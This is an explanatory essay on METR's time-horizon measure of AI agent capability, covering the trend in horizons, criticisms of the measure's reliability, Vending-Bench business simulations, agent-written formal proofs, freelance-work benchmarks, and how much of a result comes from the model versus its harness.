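ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log<sub>2</sub>(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, α reflects the agent's ability, and β sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which *p* is 50%.

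Suppose β is 0.7, so that each doubling of task length roughly halves the odds of success. An agent with α = 4.9 reaches even odds when log<sub>2</sub>(*t*) = 4.9 / 0.7 = 7, so its 50% horizon is 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 minutes, or about two hours. Its odds are about two to one (67%) at 64 minutes and four to one (80%) at 32 minutes, so its 80% horizon is about half an hour.

A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

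### Neither a running time nor a step count

An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person two hours in a fraction of that time. METR found that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they look up less and often write a program in one go. An agent can also run for much longer than its horizon. The one that spent 81 turns waiting for a reply from "Alex Turner" could have kept waiting for a week without showing that it can complete a week-long task.

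The horizon measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, not by the number of steps, which depends on how an agent bundles its actions. But METR considers how the work fits together when it chooses tasks. It would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each take one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

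The people whose work METR times also know nothing about the project in advance, so a two-hour horizon refers to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

### From minutes to a working week

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon measure and estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes. The later estimates below come from successive versions of METR's task set, so small differences between them mean little.

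| Model | 50% time horizon | When METR reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 50 minutes | March 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours | December 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | February 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a work week | November 2026 |

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November 2026 and added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The last row of the table comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information for both the work-week figure and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon would grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original doubling time of seven months.

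The new tasks were necessary because the old ones had become too easy. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The problem was already visible in February, when the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The task set had only 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably, which leaves few tasks for measuring how much better the next model is.

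Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours, or one work week. By March, Cotra expected over 100 hours. The January forecast was too low. The March forecast may have been too high, but the measurements are too rough to be sure.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR's update also included tasks without a clear right answer, chosen for their relevance to AI research. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

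One explanation is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the result, as it can for much of coding and mathematics. It may take months to learn whether a research direction was good, so a developer can't easily reward a model for choosing a good one.

These results don't distinguish poor judgement from a loss of coherence. A model could fail to design a useful test because it loses track of the purpose halfway through, or because its first idea was poor. Scoring a philosophical argument can take only a few steps, so weak results there suggest that some of the gap isn't due to task length.

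### How reliable are the numbers?

The growth in time horizons is better established than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis with different assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more.

METR lacks a valid measured human time for many tasks. Nguyen and Fithian analysed 228 tasks and 26 models in October 2026 and found that METR had used an expert's estimate instead for 29% of the tasks. The share is much higher among long tasks. In Time Horizon 1.1, which METR (2026) released in January, people had been timed on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

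Even the measured times leave out failed attempts. If two people finish a task in four hours and a third gives up after ten, METR records four hours, although the task is harder than that suggests. ErnestScribbler found that counting failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR points out a bias in the other direction, since experts who knew the project would finish sooner than METR's contractors.

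If METR's estimates of how long tasks take people were off by as much as people usually differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for harder tasks. If it had, a typical professional would need more time for the long tasks than METR estimates, and this bias could also change the doubling time.

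Nguyen and Fithian questioned whether equal increases in the horizon mean equal progress. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of their estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

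They do not dispute the exponential growth. Their estimates of each model's ability, made without converting it to hours, were almost identical to METR's once rescaled. This suggests METR's chart tracks software ability well, even if its hours should not be taken literally. But it doesn't show that tasks of 40 or 400 hours will follow the same pattern as shorter ones. There may be another flat stretch, where the horizon rises quickly with little improvement in the model, or a steep one.

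Estimates of these horizons also depend on the statistical method, especially with so few long tasks. METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable models of progress to the data, which matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

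The same analysis found that 80% horizons could be wrong by a factor of about ten. The length of a horizon depends on whether it describes a typical task or an average over easy and hard ones. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of typical one-hour tasks, but a third of one-hour tasks are unusually hard and it succeeds at only 60% of those. Its average success rate is 80%, so its 80% horizon across all tasks is one hour. Its 80% horizon on typical tasks alone would be longer.

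A user may also want an agent that succeeds every time. Zhao describes an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of how long a task can be for an agent to still have a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. On average, that length was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, whereas under the half-life model it would be four times shorter. The smaller reduction fits GPT-5's results, since an agent that succeeds at a task once will often succeed at it again.

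### Running a business for 20 million tokens

METR's tasks end when the agent submits its work, but a business keeps running, so one false belief can cost money every day until the agent corrects it. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested this by having an agent run a simulated vending machine, which involves ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model had some runs that failed because the agent misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or pursued something irrelevant, and agents rarely recovered. A full context window does not seem to have been the main cause.

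For example, an agent might believe that an order has arrived two days before it does, try to fill the machine, and get an error. A coherent agent would check the delivery date and wait, but one that trusts its belief may decide that the supplier has cheated it and spend weeks writing complaints while the machine stands empty. An agent can fail this way even when no step is difficult and it hasn't forgotten any instructions.

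These models are almost two years old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current models. The large difference between good and bad runs is still a useful warning, because someone who leaves an agent in charge of a business gets only one run, which can go badly even if the average is high.

### Proofs that took days or weeks

In the autumn of 2026, three mathematical projects went well beyond the length of METR's tasks:

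- OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem on 8 September. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, as Live Science (2026) reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.
- Also in September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to Zhang, Peng and colleagues. The team of 1,000 agents mentioned earlier reproduced such a proof later.
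- In October, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. Its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes 24 days of work by dozens of agents under the direction of its staff. They also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

If all 10,000 of OpenAI's agents ran for the full 88 hours, they worked a total of 880,000 hours, or about 100 years. But that total doesn't measure how long any one agent stayed coherent. METR's rule about the 1,000 maths problems also applies here, at least to the parts of a proof that agents can work on separately.

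A proof checker removes much of the difficulty of long tasks. It accepts a proof only if every inference follows from the axioms, definitions and results it has already accepted. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 lemmas, or intermediate results, and an agent proves each one correctly 99% of the time. Without a checker, the whole proof would be free of mistakes in only 0.004% of cases. With a checker, an agent that succeeded in only 20% of its attempts could retry each lemma until its proof was accepted. It would need about 5,000 attempts on average, and no mistakes would carry forward into the finished proof.

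The checker also makes it easier for one agent to hand work to another. An agent that uses a lemma needs to know what the lemma states, but not how another agent proved it or what that agent tried first. The accepted lemmas are a shared record, like the position of the disks in MAKER, so agents don't have to rely on summaries that could distort earlier results. An agent can start with an empty context window and still build on weeks of work.

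A checker can't detect whether the agents are proving the right thing. If someone defines a term wrongly, a proof can pass every check and establish a different theorem, just as the Lisbon agent could make a consistent set of bookings for the wrong day. A checker also can't identify which lemmas are worth proving, so a team might produce thousands of correct results that are no use.

For Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification, published proofs already contained much of the strategy, and people also directed the agents. The agents still had an enormous amount of work to do, including filling gaps in the published arguments, but they did not have to discover the overall approach. These projects are therefore better evidence that agents can carry out a long plan than that they can invent one.

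The Navier–Stokes proof is stronger evidence about invention because there was no published solution to follow, but how much of the approach came from people is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

Cotra argues that very long tasks in general may be easier to divide than shorter ones. An hour of debugging is hard to split among several people because each change depends on the last. A software project that would take one person a month usually has parts that different people can build at the same time, and a project of several years nearly always does. If agents could reliably complete 80-hour pieces, a team of AI managers and workers might be able to keep making progress on a project of any size.

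Cotra doubts that this will fully work. Members of a team benefit from an understanding of the whole project that their written records don't capture. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might take two months. Planning would then be the longest task for a single agent, and that agent's horizon would still limit what the team could do.

### Paid work without a checker

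Most paid work can't be checked automatically the way a formal proof can. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is judged at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

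That is very fast progress, but the best agent still fails almost three projects in five. GPT-6 Astra has a time horizon of about a work week on METR's tasks but fails roughly four in five freelance projects. A client may describe the work loosely and reject it for a fault that no automatic test would catch. The agent may also lack a skill the project needs, so a low score doesn't show that it failed to stay coherent.

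Epoch AI, a research group, tested six current models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six, including the two in the title, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR similarly found in its earlier research that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

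*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates this gap using figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. However, the benchmark horizons were converted into METR's units from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than measured by METR. The conversion adds error, and 80% horizons are already less certain than 50% horizons. The gap is probably real, but the factor of 33 is not a reliable estimate of its size.

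### How much is due to the model and how much to the harness?

A time horizon measures a model together with its harness. Before testing a model, METR tries it on a small set of tasks to choose a suitable harness, such as a simple ReAct loop, Claude Code or Codex. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out what the model can do, but two models' horizons may then differ partly because of their harnesses.

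Chen and colleagues think the harness is often the limiting factor, rather than the model. But they still list working out how much of an agent's performance comes from each among the field's most important open measurement problems. A fair comparison has to change only one of the two.

The tests of COMPASS kept the model fixed, and the change of harness roughly doubled its BrowseComp score, though COMPASS also used more computation.

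In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes (further trains) an existing model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the researchers worked alongside the models and could correct them, so the study doesn't show how much longer Fable 5 could work alone than Opus 4.6.

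Xia and colleagues' results with search agents allow both comparisons at once. They tested two models with and without FoldAgent, the folding method.

| Average accuracy | No context management | FoldAgent | Gain from FoldAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 51.8% | 57.5% | 5.7 points |
| Qwen3.5 | 54.4% | 64.9% | 10.5 points |
| Gain from using Qwen3.5 | 2.6 points | 7.4 points | |

Changing both the model and the harness adds 13.1 points. If we change the model first, it accounts for 2.6 points and the harness for 10.5. If we change the harness first, the model accounts for 7.4 points and the harness for 5.7. The splits differ because Qwen3.5 makes better use of FoldAgent than the original model does. Neither order is more correct, so even perfect measurements wouldn't give a single figure for the model's contribution.

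The same problem affects the headline results. Fable 5.2's lead on the Remote Labor Index is due entirely to the model only if the other models had equally suitable harnesses. For the proof projects, a useful test would give an older model the same checker, number of agents and human direction, and give the newer model only a simple loop.

Better models can also make parts of a harness unnecessary, as happened with Anthropic's context resets. A proof checker is harder to replace, because its value comes from not sharing the model's mistakes.
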